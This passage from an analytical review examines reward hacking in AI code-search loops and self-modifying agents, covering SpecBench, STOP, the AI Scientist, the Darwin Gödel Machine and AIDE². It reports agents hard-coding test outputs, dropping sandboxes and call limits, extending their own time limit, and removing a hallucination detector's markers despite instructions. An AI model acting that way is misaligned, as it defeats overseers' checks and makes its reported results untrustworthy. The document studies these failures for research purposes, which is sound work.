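The study also found that the problem grew during the search. On the kernel tasks, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The abstract calls this a rise in the percentage of reward hacking, but the paper's text describes it as the gap between two success rates, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 73.8%.

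Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps find most of the real improvements and that later steps increasingly select exploits. The widening gap fits this account, but it could also arise if the proportion of false gains stayed the same while more tasks showed gains. For example, if one visible gain in three is real throughout the search, and the share of tasks with a visible gain rises from 40% after 10 steps to 87% after 100, the gap grows from about 27 points to 58. Under both explanations, a longer search leaves the developer with more false improvements. But the widening gap alone doesn't establish that a later improvement is less trustworthy than an earlier one.

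### Asking the model to review its own search

The researchers also tested a remedy they call retrospection. The model was periodically given the search history, including code changes and scores, and prompted to judge whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If its answer was yes, the warning was added to later prompts. Three versions ran this review with a fixed probability after each step, and a fourth ran it whenever the visible score reached a new best.

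| When the model reviews the search | Reward hacking, kernel tasks | Reward hacking, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after 15% of steps reduced reward hacking on the kernel tasks by 17 points, while reviewing after 10% or 20% didn't reduce it. There is no obvious reason why only the middle frequency would work, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, because an exploit is likely to show up as a sudden gain. This method gave the best result on the kernel tasks but the worst on ALE-Bench.

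Retrospection affects only what the model proposes next. It doesn't change the score or remove a suspect candidate, so the loop can keep building on an exploit the model has already flagged. A review that could reject candidates would be a stronger test of whether models can keep exploits out of their own searches, although it might also reject real improvements.

### SpecBench and the size of the program

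In SpecBench, published in May 2026, agents have to build 30 programs. The reference versions range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. On average, a task has 59 visible tests of single features and 93 held-out tests, most of which combine features. Each reference version passes both sets, so it is possible to pass all the tests. The gap is again the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

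Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 searches with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they paired with several other models. Visible scores were usually close to 100%, while held-out scores varied widely.

The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. According to the abstract, it grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The figure in the body of the paper is 27 points, and it is the trend in the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, so a typical run's gap may grow more slowly. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

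Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger program has far more interactions between features than its visible tests can cover. That is plausible, but larger programs are also harder to write, and the trend is consistent with both explanations.

### Three ways to search

The agents ran under three search strategies. Linear improves one program step by step and returns the last version. Autoresearch also follows a single line of changes but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE explores a tree of versions, choosing the most promising one at each step. It can draft a new program, fix a bug or improve working code. Weco makes AIDE, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison.

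No strategy was consistently best. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points with all three strategies. With Codex, AIDE gave the highest held-out score and Autoresearch had the largest gap, but AIDE had the largest gap with OpenCode. These results don't favour Weco's product, AIDE, and the paper's most striking exploit comes from an AIDE run.

The Linear strategy doesn't choose between versions by score, yet Claude Code's gap was about as large with it as with strategies that do. The agent can keep revising its code until the visible tests pass, so it optimises against them even when no outer search selects between versions.

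Longer searches didn't close the gap either. Zhao and colleagues averaged over the middle half of the runs, to limit the effect of extreme cases, and found a positive gap throughout the search for every agent. The worst cases persisted and often became worse as the search went on.

### Adding richer tests

If the visible tests check features only one at a time, an obvious remedy is to add tests that combine features. Zhao and colleagues tried this at two levels, first adding some combinations and then adding ones about as difficult as those in the held-out tests. They kept the held-out tests the same.

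Adding combinations cut the gap for an SQL database from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 held-out tests, worth about nine points each, so the improvement amounts to roughly three tests. The gap grew by 25 points for a C compiler and hardly changed for several other programs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help when an agent has the necessary skill but lacked feedback, and can make results worse when the combinations are too hard for it.

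### The compiler that looked up its answers

The clearest exploit in SpecBench came from a search for a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Codex wrote the code and AIDE chose between versions. At one point, the search had produced a real 7,900-line compiler that passed about half of the visible tests.

Codex then switched to running the visible test programs through GCC, an existing C compiler on the same machine, and storing their printed output in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" converts its input into a short code called a hash, looks that up in the table, and produces a program that prints the stored output. It has no code for reading or translating C.

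| | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

AIDE selected the lookup table because its visible score was higher. The table works like a squaring function that hard-codes 4 for 2 and 9 for 3, but on a much larger scale. Unlike GenProg's deletions, it took planning and a fair amount of new code. More computing time for the same search would not have fixed this, because the search had already found the better program and abandoned it.

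Selecting versions by an equal mix of the original and held-out test scores would still have favoured the lookup table, by 48.5% to 48%. A developer could instead reject any version that falls below a minimum held-out score, though a search that used those results many times would start to fit the held-out tests too.

### A compiler built under supervision

Zhao and colleagues also tested Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line Rust program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under what they describe as continuous human supervision. Its developers had never used SpecBench. They relied on the GCC torture tests, a set of more than 900 C programs for checking compilers, and the compiler passes them all.

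On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for AIDE runs on the same task was 55 points. Nearly all the compiler's failures involved invalid C programs that it should have rejected. For example, it accepted a call that passed three arguments to a function with two parameters, and a `break` statement outside any loop. The developers' main test suite, the torture tests, would not have revealed these failures because it checks only that valid programs work.

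The 14.5-point gap is probably an underestimate. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 come from the torture tests, which the compiler's developers had used all along. If the compiler passes all 150, as it should, then it passes about 99 of the other 149, or 66%. The gap on tests that were new to it would then be about 31 points.

The case also weakens Zhao and colleagues' claim that SpecBench's held-out tests require nothing beyond what the specification and visible tests call for. In the compiler task, 61 held-out tests check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, but Zhao and colleagues describe the visible tests as covering features such as arithmetic, pointers and functions. A compiler that accepts invalid programs is faulty, but the fault is a missing feature rather than a failure to combine features that work separately.

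### Does the gap count inability as gaming?

Zhao and colleagues' inspection of the programs supports the objection that the gap also counts unintentional failures as gaming. They sorted the programs into genuine solutions, failures to connect features, missed edge cases and deliberate exploits. Deliberate exploits were rare, while failures to connect features were far more common, especially with weaker models.

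One SQL database, for example, had separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each part worked on its own, so the program passed every visible test. But the parts had no shared record of which columns existed, so the grouping code couldn't find a column that came from a join, and the program passed only 35% of the held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues say that the agent that wrote it was not deliberately gaming the tests. The database's gap of 65 points between visible and held-out tests is two-thirds as large as the lookup table's, but a developer could keep working on the database and would have to discard the lookup table.

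The gap can also be small because the code doesn't work at all, as with the compilers from some AIDE runs, which had a gap of zero. The gap is therefore only meaningful alongside the held-out score.

Whether the database counts as specification gaming depends more on whether optimising against the visible tests caused the shortfall than on intent, which GenProg also lacked. If the agent would have written the same database from the specification alone, the tests merely failed to reveal the limits of its ability. SpecBench's results don't show this directly, because the agent had visible tests in every version of the experiment. The held-out tests are also generally harder than the visible ones, so an agent of limited skill would do worse on them even if it had never seen a test.

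The experiment with richer tests comes closest to separating the two explanations, because its last stage made the visible tests about as hard as the held-out ones. An agent that can't combine features should then fail visible tests too, which would lower its visible score and narrow the gap. For several programs the gap hardly changed, and for the compiler it grew. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, but that alone should have lowered both scores. If the visible score included the added tests, some agents must have learned to pass the combinations they could see without handling similar ones they couldn't, which is overfitting even where no agent tried to cheat.

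## Agents that edit their own scaffolding, 2023 to 2025

A self-modifying agent works on its own scaffolding, whereas in the searches described so far, one system improves another program. Self-modifying programs are older than language models. In the 1980s, a program called EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that it relied heavily on its user to judge the results and discard the bad ones. A system without such a user needs an automatic way to decide whether a change to itself is an improvement.

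### The Gödel machine's proof requirement

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed mathematical proof as the test. A Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any of its own code. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its initial code and a utility function u, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

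u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching).

The machine runs the rewrite only once it has such a proof. The right-hand side includes the value of every rewrite that the present code might find later. If waiting for one of those were better, the inequality would be false, and consistent axioms could not prove it. Schmidhuber concludes that any change the machine makes is the best available, given its utility function and axioms. The proof also covers the later self-changes that follow from this one, because they affect future reward.

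The drawback is that the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Some true statements have no proof, and a real machine would often run out of time or memory before finding the proofs that do exist. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice for agents built on language models. For example, whether a tool for running tests helps an agent depends on how the model was trained and on the agent's task.

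Agents that edit their own scaffolding use a benchmark score instead of a proof to judge their changes. A score is far easier to obtain but guarantees much less. It covers a limited number of tasks, depends partly on luck, and measures the current agent without accounting for changes it will make later. It is also easier to corrupt. Schmidhuber allows only six instructions to alter a proof, and designed them so that none can insert a false theorem. A benchmark score comes from ordinary files and logs, which an agent may be able to edit.

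Even a proof doesn't rule out specification gaming, because the proof is about the utility function, not the purpose behind it. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine gets the most reward by repeatedly activating a pleasure centre as fast as possible. There, a Gödel machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. If its developer had wanted anything else, this would be specification gaming, even though the machine had proved the deletion useful under its utility function. In one of his example axioms, Schmidhuber also assumes that only outside inputs can change the part of memory that holds the reward signal. Some of the systems below had no such protection for their scores.

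### STOP, an improver that improves itself

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to improve a small piece of scaffolding they call an improver. An improver I takes a utility function u, a solution s and a language model L, and returns a solution, I(u, s, L), that should score higher. The first improver prompts the model for several new versions of the solution and returns the one with the highest utility.

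Since an improver is a program, it can also work on its own code. STOP scores an improver by its average result over a set D of tasks,

û(I) = (1 ÷ |D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L)),

and in each round it applies the current improver to itself with û as the utility function. The model's weights never change.

The main task was to work out a hidden rule from ten-bit strings, some of which were mislabeled. The average score on held-out instances rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5. One improver that GPT-4 had evolved on this task also beat the original improver on five new tasks without further changes. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on another task.

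These gains on new problems suggest that the improver really had improved. But the search also exploited a mistake in the utility function, which counted the predictions that matched the correct labels and divided by the number of labels. Some generated code returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the evaluator reported an "accuracy" of over 1000% instead of an error.

This can happen because numpy, the Python library involved, compares a column of values with a row by checking every entry in one against every entry in the other. With 100 labels, that makes 10,000 comparisons. If half of them match, the evaluator divides 5,000 by 100 and reports an accuracy of 5,000%.

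### Ignored limits and a missing sandbox

STOP also limited how often an improver could call the language model and the utility function. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce these limits, most of the generated programs stayed within them at first. The programs that exceeded them scored better and the improver kept those, so selection alone produced the gaming, as in the triangle program.

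When GPT-4 rewrote the improver's code, it also often left out the limits that the first version contained as instructions, giving "simplification" as the reason. In at least one case, it tried to create a new language-model object with larger limits. Zelikman and colleagues moved the limits into the description of the utility function, which the improver receives as input and doesn't rewrite.

They then measured how often the model would drop a safety restriction. They added a sandbox, which limits what generated code can do, and asked the model for 10,000 independent improvements to the original improver. They used a simple text search to count the versions that appeared to run code outside the sandbox.

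| Model | No warning | With a warning against removing the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12% | 0.17% |

The warning made no statistically significant difference. The models' comments gave reasons such as efficiency, and none mentioned a harmful purpose. A text search can overcount by flagging harmless code and undercount by missing less obvious ways around the sandbox.

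Even a rate as low as 0.42% per proposal adds up over a long search. If proposals are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 drops the sandbox is about 88%. Whether that proposal survives depends on its score. The experiment did not measure survival, because it counted proposals without selecting among them.

### The AI Scientist's time limit

The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them, behaved similarly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a first-hand account of a run in which the system changed its own time limit from two hours to four and relaunched itself. The paper is a sequel to the earlier collection of anecdotes about evolutionary search, and its evidence has the same limits.

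The edit was close to the system's normal work. According to *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), the system tests an idea by using a coding assistant to revise an experiment file up to five times. When a system changes code until an experiment runs, changing a limit will sometimes be the easiest way to make it run.

There is little reason to think the AI Scientist planned this. In the same independent evaluation, it failed to run five of twelve ideas because of coding errors. In another experiment, it was supposed to compare four values of a setting but used the same value throughout.

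The AI Scientist edited experiments, and no score decided which changes to its own code survived, so it was not strictly a self-modifying agent. *The AI Scientist* (2024) mentions research on the system's own code only as a future possibility. The case is still relevant to agents that edit themselves because it shows that a time limit offers little protection when the agent can change it.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

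The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) applies the search loop to a complete coding agent. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files, which could replace a file but not part of it. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations, each of which produced one new agent in four steps:

1. The search picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then proposes one improvement.
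3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The search scores the child on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive lets the search return to an agent that looked unpromising at first. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and already has n children that can edit code, its weight in parent selection is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n).

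The search picks parents in proportion to this weight, from among the agents with less than a perfect score. An agent that solves half its tasks starts with a weight of 0.5, but after nine working children its weight is 0.05. The search is then about as likely to pick it as a childless agent that solves only 20% of its tasks. A high score increases an agent's influence on later generations, but no agent can dominate the search.

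The diagnosis step gives o1 information including the problem report, the agent's failed patch, the benchmark's private tests and the test results. o1 writes its proposal as a software issue for the parent to solve. The private tests are held out from the agent, which never sees them when it attempts a benchmark task, but they are visible to the DGM's search loop. Their results decide which agents become parents, and o1 can read the tests before suggesting a change.

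Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could let hard-coded answers into the agent. They asked in their prompt for improvements that would work on any project, and they found no sign of memorised tests when they read the logs and code changes.

The search scores agents in stages to save money. On SWE-bench Verified, each agent first attempts 10 tasks, to check that it can still edit code, and then 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140. Running one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, and the whole search cost about $22,000 and took two weeks. But the cheaper stages are noisy. An agent with a true solve rate of 40% will score between 34% and 46% on 60 tasks about two-thirds of the time.

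The DGM can change its tools, prompts and workflow, but it can't change the language model's weights, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The paper is less clear about whether it can change the evaluator. The main text limits changes to the agent's own code, but the ethics statement also includes "evaluation harnesses" in the scope of self-improvement.

### From 20% to 50% on SWE-bench

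The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The search found useful features, such as the ability to replace a specific piece of text in a file and to make several attempts at a task before choosing the best. These are ordinary engineering improvements that don't depend on a weakness in the benchmark.

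Zhang and colleagues also tested restricted versions of the DGM. For Polyglot, this comparison uses a 50-task subset.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-improvement and the archive are both essential. The archive clearly helped, but the evidence for self-improvement is weaker. When the first agent wrote all the changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, nearly two-thirds of the full gain. The remaining 11 points may reflect agents becoming better at modifying themselves, but some of the difference could be chance. The reported repeat runs were on Polyglot, where three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3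 points.

The Polyglot results also show that a search can produce an inflated score without any exploit. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both. When a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, it partly selects for luck on those tasks. The drop of 7.3 points is about one standard deviation of chance variation on 50 tasks, so luck could explain it without an exploit.

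The SWE-bench tasks were also not very varied. Of the 200 tasks in all three stages, 153 came from the web framework Django and the other 47 from two more projects. An agent that had adapted to Django's conventions would do well on this selection. Zhang and colleagues also chose SWE-bench Verified because they believed all its tasks were solvable, which OpenAI disputed in a later audit.

### Do the transfer tests rule out overfitting?

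To check for overfitting, Zhang and colleagues tested the best agents with other language models and on the other benchmark. The original SWE-bench search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the agents in the Polyglot search used o3-mini to solve tasks.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
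| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

They argue that these results reflect general skill rather than "overfitting or exploitation of benchmark-specific artifacts". The first four rows can't support that claim because they change the model but keep the benchmark. This tests whether an improvement depends on one model, but a table of memorised benchmark answers would work with any model.

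The last two rows are proper held-out tests. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot and came within two points of the agent evolved on Polyglot, which is strong evidence that most of its gains were useful outside SWE-bench. The evidence for transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench is much weaker. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the agent evolved on SWE-bench, and even with 200 tasks a 4.5-point gain could easily be chance.

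That imbalance could have arisen without the Polyglot agent gaming its benchmark. Polyglot exercises mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so a search on them gives an agent little reason to develop tools for large projects. Zhang and colleagues say that some adaptation to the type of task is to be expected and even desirable.

The Polyglot agent seems to have adapted to o3-mini, the language model used during the search. It gained only about one point with either version of Claude, too little to distinguish from noise, although Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence of generality. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent had already solved 32.0% of the tasks, more than the evolved agent solved with o3-mini. The search may mainly have found ways to help o3-mini do what Claude could already do.

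In a further test, the search used only Python exercises. The resulting agent did about as well in other languages as an agent evolved on all of them, which is evidence that it had not learned tricks specific to Python.

### The hallucination experiment

The DGM's clearest case of gaming came from a separate experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the agent. When the agent's working history became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one example, it reported running and passing six tests when none had run. Sakana AI's own account of the project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, explains that the invented logs then became part of the agent's context. The agent later treated them as evidence that its code worked.

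This could lead the agent to treat a broken patch as tested and submit it. It did not inflate the benchmark score, because the benchmark ran the real tests afterwards.

To detect invented tool calls, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code write special markers into its log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in text the model had written, the model must have been imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and scored from 0 to 2 on each. It earned one point if no hallucinations were detected, and in that case could earn a second by using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

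The search ran for 150 iterations. The score measured only how the agent used its tools, so the search could not optimise directly for solving the tasks. The agents could not access the checking functions while modifying their code, but they could edit the code that wrote the markers.

| | Node 96 | Node 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.67 | 2.0 |
| Approach | Better tracking of real tool use, and attempts to remove invented calls | Stopped writing the markers |
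| Zhang and colleagues' verdict | Partly solved the problem | Gamed the score |

Node 96 had the second-highest score of the run. Its ancestors first improved the tracking of tool use, then tried several remedies. One remedy deleted an invented tool call from the model's output when the code detected that no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues count this as a partial solution without gaming, which seems fair, because the false results can then no longer mislead the agent. But the deletion also removes the text that the detector checks for, and the model still has not run the test it reported. Whether such an edit is a repair or an exploit depends on what the agent does next, and the score measured that only indirectly.

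Node 114 reached a perfect score after two modifications. Earlier versions had logged each tool's name, input and result under the special markers. The new version logged the same information under ordinary labels such as "name" and "input", although the agent had explicit instructions not to change the markers. Without the markers, the detector could not find any tool calls the model was still inventing.

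With only three tasks, the scores of the good and bad solutions were very close. If each task earned a whole number of points, node 96's score of 1.67 means five points out of six, one fewer than node 114. A developer who took the highest-scoring agent would have got the one with the broken detector. The same thing happened when AIDE selected the lookup table over a real compiler.

Sakana AI says the exploit was easy to spot because the DGM keeps a record of every change. The company writes that the DGM removed the markers "in some cases", so node 114 may not have been the only one, but neither account gives a rate.

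### What node 114 shows about intent

The change to node 114 could be innocent. A comment in the code describes it as replacing text markers with a structured format, and programmers often reorganise logs this way. The new log also kept the information about each tool call, which a model trying to hide its behaviour might also have removed.

The comment refers to the replacement of the markers, which the model had been instructed to leave alone. Deliberate cheating could have produced the same comment. Sakana AI describes the change as "sabotaging" the detector, which is accurate about the effect but doesn't establish a motive. The published code is compatible with deliberate cheating, a careless reorganisation or a misunderstood instruction.

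Zhang and colleagues report that gaming occurred more often when the agents could see the checking functions, although they don't say how much more often. If selection among blind changes were the only cause, access to these functions should make no difference. The higher rate suggests that the model used what it read when it proposed changes. It doesn't establish intent to deceive, since a model might treat the checking code as part of the specification and write whatever satisfies it.

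Hiding the functions evidently helped, but the agent could still edit the markers, so it could break the detector without knowing how it worked. Instructing the agent not to touch the markers was less secure than storing them where it could not edit them.

### What SICA and Hyperagents let an agent edit

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes SICA, which Zhang and colleagues consider the system most similar to the DGM. Like the DGM, SICA uses one agent both to solve coding tasks and to rewrite itself. It can edit its entire Python codebase, including its prompts. Its score on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%.

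The DGM and SICA differ mainly in how they choose which agent to modify. The DGM can return to any working agent in its archive, while SICA builds on the best one so far. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the DGM, modelled on SICA, that "always modifies the best agent", and it reached 39.7% on SWE-bench. Because this test compares search rules within the DGM, it doesn't show which complete system is better.

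SICA also optimizes for lower cost and running time. These goals are reasonable, since an agent that solves slightly more tasks at ten times the price may be useless, but they reward doing less work, as genetic improvement does. An agent that stops checking its patches will be cheaper and faster, and it will lose benchmark points only on tasks where the checks would have caught a mistake.

Hyperagents, a successor to the DGM, lets the agent edit the code that modifies it. In the DGM, people wrote the prompts for the diagnosis step, which stay the same throughout the search. Zhang and colleagues also suggest letting an agent edit the archive and the rule for choosing parents, which they kept fixed to limit the computing required. This could allow better search methods, but an agent could also make its own descendants more likely to be picked without improving their scores. Zhang and colleagues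 raise the possibility of an unmodifiable component that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

Agents' starting scores have also risen since 2025. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists Live-SWE-agent, which creates new tools while it works and improved from 70.6% to 75.4% on SWE-bench Verified. An agent that already solves 70% of the tasks has less room for real improvement than one that starts at 20%, so flaws in the evaluator can account for a larger share of any gain.

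### Counterparts in genetic repair

Most of these exploits resemble ones that GenProg found with random edits more than a decade earlier.

| In a language-model system | In genetic repair | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| STOP returned predictions in the wrong shape and scored over 1000% | GenProg's harness recorded PHP crashes as passes | The evaluator misread abnormal output |
| STOP ignored its call limits, and the AI Scientist extended its time limit | Programs slept forever to avoid a check on processor use | Nothing outside the candidate enforced the limit properly |
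| STOP's model proposed code that ran outside the sandbox | Candidates killed the process that had started them | Generated code could interfere with its surroundings |
| Node 114 removed the detector's markers | GenProg deleted the trusted output file | The candidate could remove evidence the evaluator needed |

The closest match is in the last row. In both cases, the evaluator counted missing evidence as success. GenProg deleted a file, while node 114 rewrote working code and kept the log usable, so node 114's change looks much more like one a developer would approve.

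The sandbox comparison is weaker because GenProg's candidates gained nothing by killing other processes, and Zelikman and colleagues did not test whether running without the sandbox improved a score.

GenProg has no counterpart to the invented test results. Its candidates could game the evaluator, but GenProg never wrote an account of its own work and then relied on it. It also could not disobey instructions, because it could not read them. Developers can use instructions as another way to tell a language model what they want. In the DGM experiment, however, the score did not penalise breaking the instruction, and the agent that broke it scored highest.

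## Does gaming grow or shrink over generations of self-modification?

When a search produces one program that games its tests, the damage is limited to that program. But a self-modifying agent passes its scaffolding on to later versions, so a tendency to game in that scaffolding could affect every task those versions attempt.

Exploits may accumulate over many generations, because an exploit that raises an agent's score helps that agent survive, and later versions inherit it unless removing it raises the score further. But gaming may decline if the search selects on results the agent can't see, because exploits then don't raise the score and the effort spent on them is wasted.

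*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found some support for both answers, although its agents shared code rather than editing themselves. The researchers trained two open models that often passed coding tests by tricking the test software, then gave other agents the models' passing submissions as examples. With ten examples from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 used a trick in 85% of its own submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%.

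In a further experiment, agents ran in a chain, each receiving the previous agent's passing submissions as examples. Across the full set of tasks, correct submissions generally diluted the tricks. On tasks that an agent could solve honestly at most half the time, the tricks persisted in several chains. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one trick became much more common along the chain, and the justifications for it in the code became more persuasive.

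A short calculation shows why difficulty matters. Suppose an agent sees k examples and a small share x of all passing submissions are tricks. The chance that its examples include a trick is about kx. If seeing one leads the agent to use it successfully with probability θ, then about kxθ of its submissions pass by trickery, while a share u pass honestly. Among the passing submissions, the new share of tricks is about

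(kθ ÷ u) × x,

so tricks spread when kθ is greater than u. With five examples and θ at 5%, kθ is 25%. The tricks die out if agents solve 80% of the tasks honestly and spread if they solve only 20%.

### Two scores in AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) tests AIDE², a self-improvement loop from Weco AI that selects on private scores. Four of AIDE²'s five developers also wrote SpecBench.

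In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task such as training a model or improving a scheduling algorithm. It edits code and sees a public score for each version until it has spent a fixed budget on tokens and computing. It then returns one solution, which the system scores on private data. Averaging over T tasks gives the agent's grade,

g(a) = (1 ÷ T) × Σ (private score of the solution that agent a returns for task t).

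In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, then proposes a rewrite of the best one so far. The rewrite replaces that agent only if it gets a higher grade.

In SpecBench's compiler search, the lookup table that won on the visible tests failed every held-out test. In AIDE², a research agent that returned such a table would get no credit for the task, and a rewrite that made it return the real compiler instead would raise its grade, which could discourage gaming.

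The design still allows some gaming. The outer loop reads the private grade after each proposal, so its rewrites can overfit to that grade even though the research agent never sees it. An exploit that raises both the public and private scores would also survive. For example, if GenProg's harness had computed both scores, it would have counted a crash as a pass on the private tests too.

AIDE² also differs from the DGM in which agent writes the changes. In the main run, the outer-loop agent was always AIDE_human, a production agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. A research agent with a tendency to game therefore never wrote its own successor.

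Srikanth and colleagues later tried one of the evolved agents in the outer loop. Three 50-step runs with that agent ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for three runs with AIDE_human in the outer loop. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive, and it compares grades, not gaming.

### Seven accepted rewrites

The main run produced 99 proposed rewrites over 8 days. The loop accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE_human scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

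Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score. A loop that selected on public scores could have accepted them, which is good evidence that the choice of score affected which agents survived. It doesn't show that the rejected agents gamed their tasks, because chance alone would put some agents ahead on one score and behind on the other.

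Chance probably affected the accepted rewrites too. Srikanth and colleagues call differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs, and the gains from the seven accepted rewrites average only about 0.011.

One change in the final agent also affected the private scoring. One task's scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the agent's code included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the faulty evaluation instead of exploiting it, and the patch probably made the scoring fairer.

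But the patch also shows that the research agent's code could change how the private score was computed. The patch makes grades harder to compare, since an agent with it can get partial credit where earlier agents got none. Suppose the benchmark had 20 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. Raising one score from 0 to 0.5 would add 0.025 to the grade, a third of the improvement. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, which would have blocked even this helpful change.

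Better evidence of real improvement comes from four benchmarks that played no part in selection. Higher scores are better on all of them.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | AIDE_human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (algorithms) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
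| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Both evolved agents did better than the starting agent on every benchmark, including the weather task, which was unlike anything used for selection. The loop's gains therefore extended beyond the tasks it selected on. The evidence that the last two accepted rewrites, at steps 63 and 85, helped is weaker, because two of the four scores rose after step 47 and two fell slightly.

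### Gaming rates on 38 kernel cases

Srikanth and colleagues measured gaming on GPU kernels, which were not among the selection tasks. Each agent had 20 steps to speed up a kernel in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trained a language or image model. They tested 38 pairings of a kernel with a training program and averaged the speeds over three repeats.

The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% for the agent from step 47 and 32% for the agent from step 85. AIDE_human's rate was 39%. A case counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast on its own but crashed or lost over half of that speed-up in training.

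These percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases out of 38. If the cases are independent, the standard error of the difference between two rates p and q is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ 38 + q(1 − q) ÷ 38).

| Comparison | Cases | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent and step 85 | 21 and 12 | 23.7 points | 11.0 points | 2.1 |
| Starting agent and step 47 | 21 and 15 | 15.8 points | 11.3 points | 1.4 |
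| AIDE_human and step 85 | 15 and 12 | 7.9 points | 10.9 points | 0.7 |

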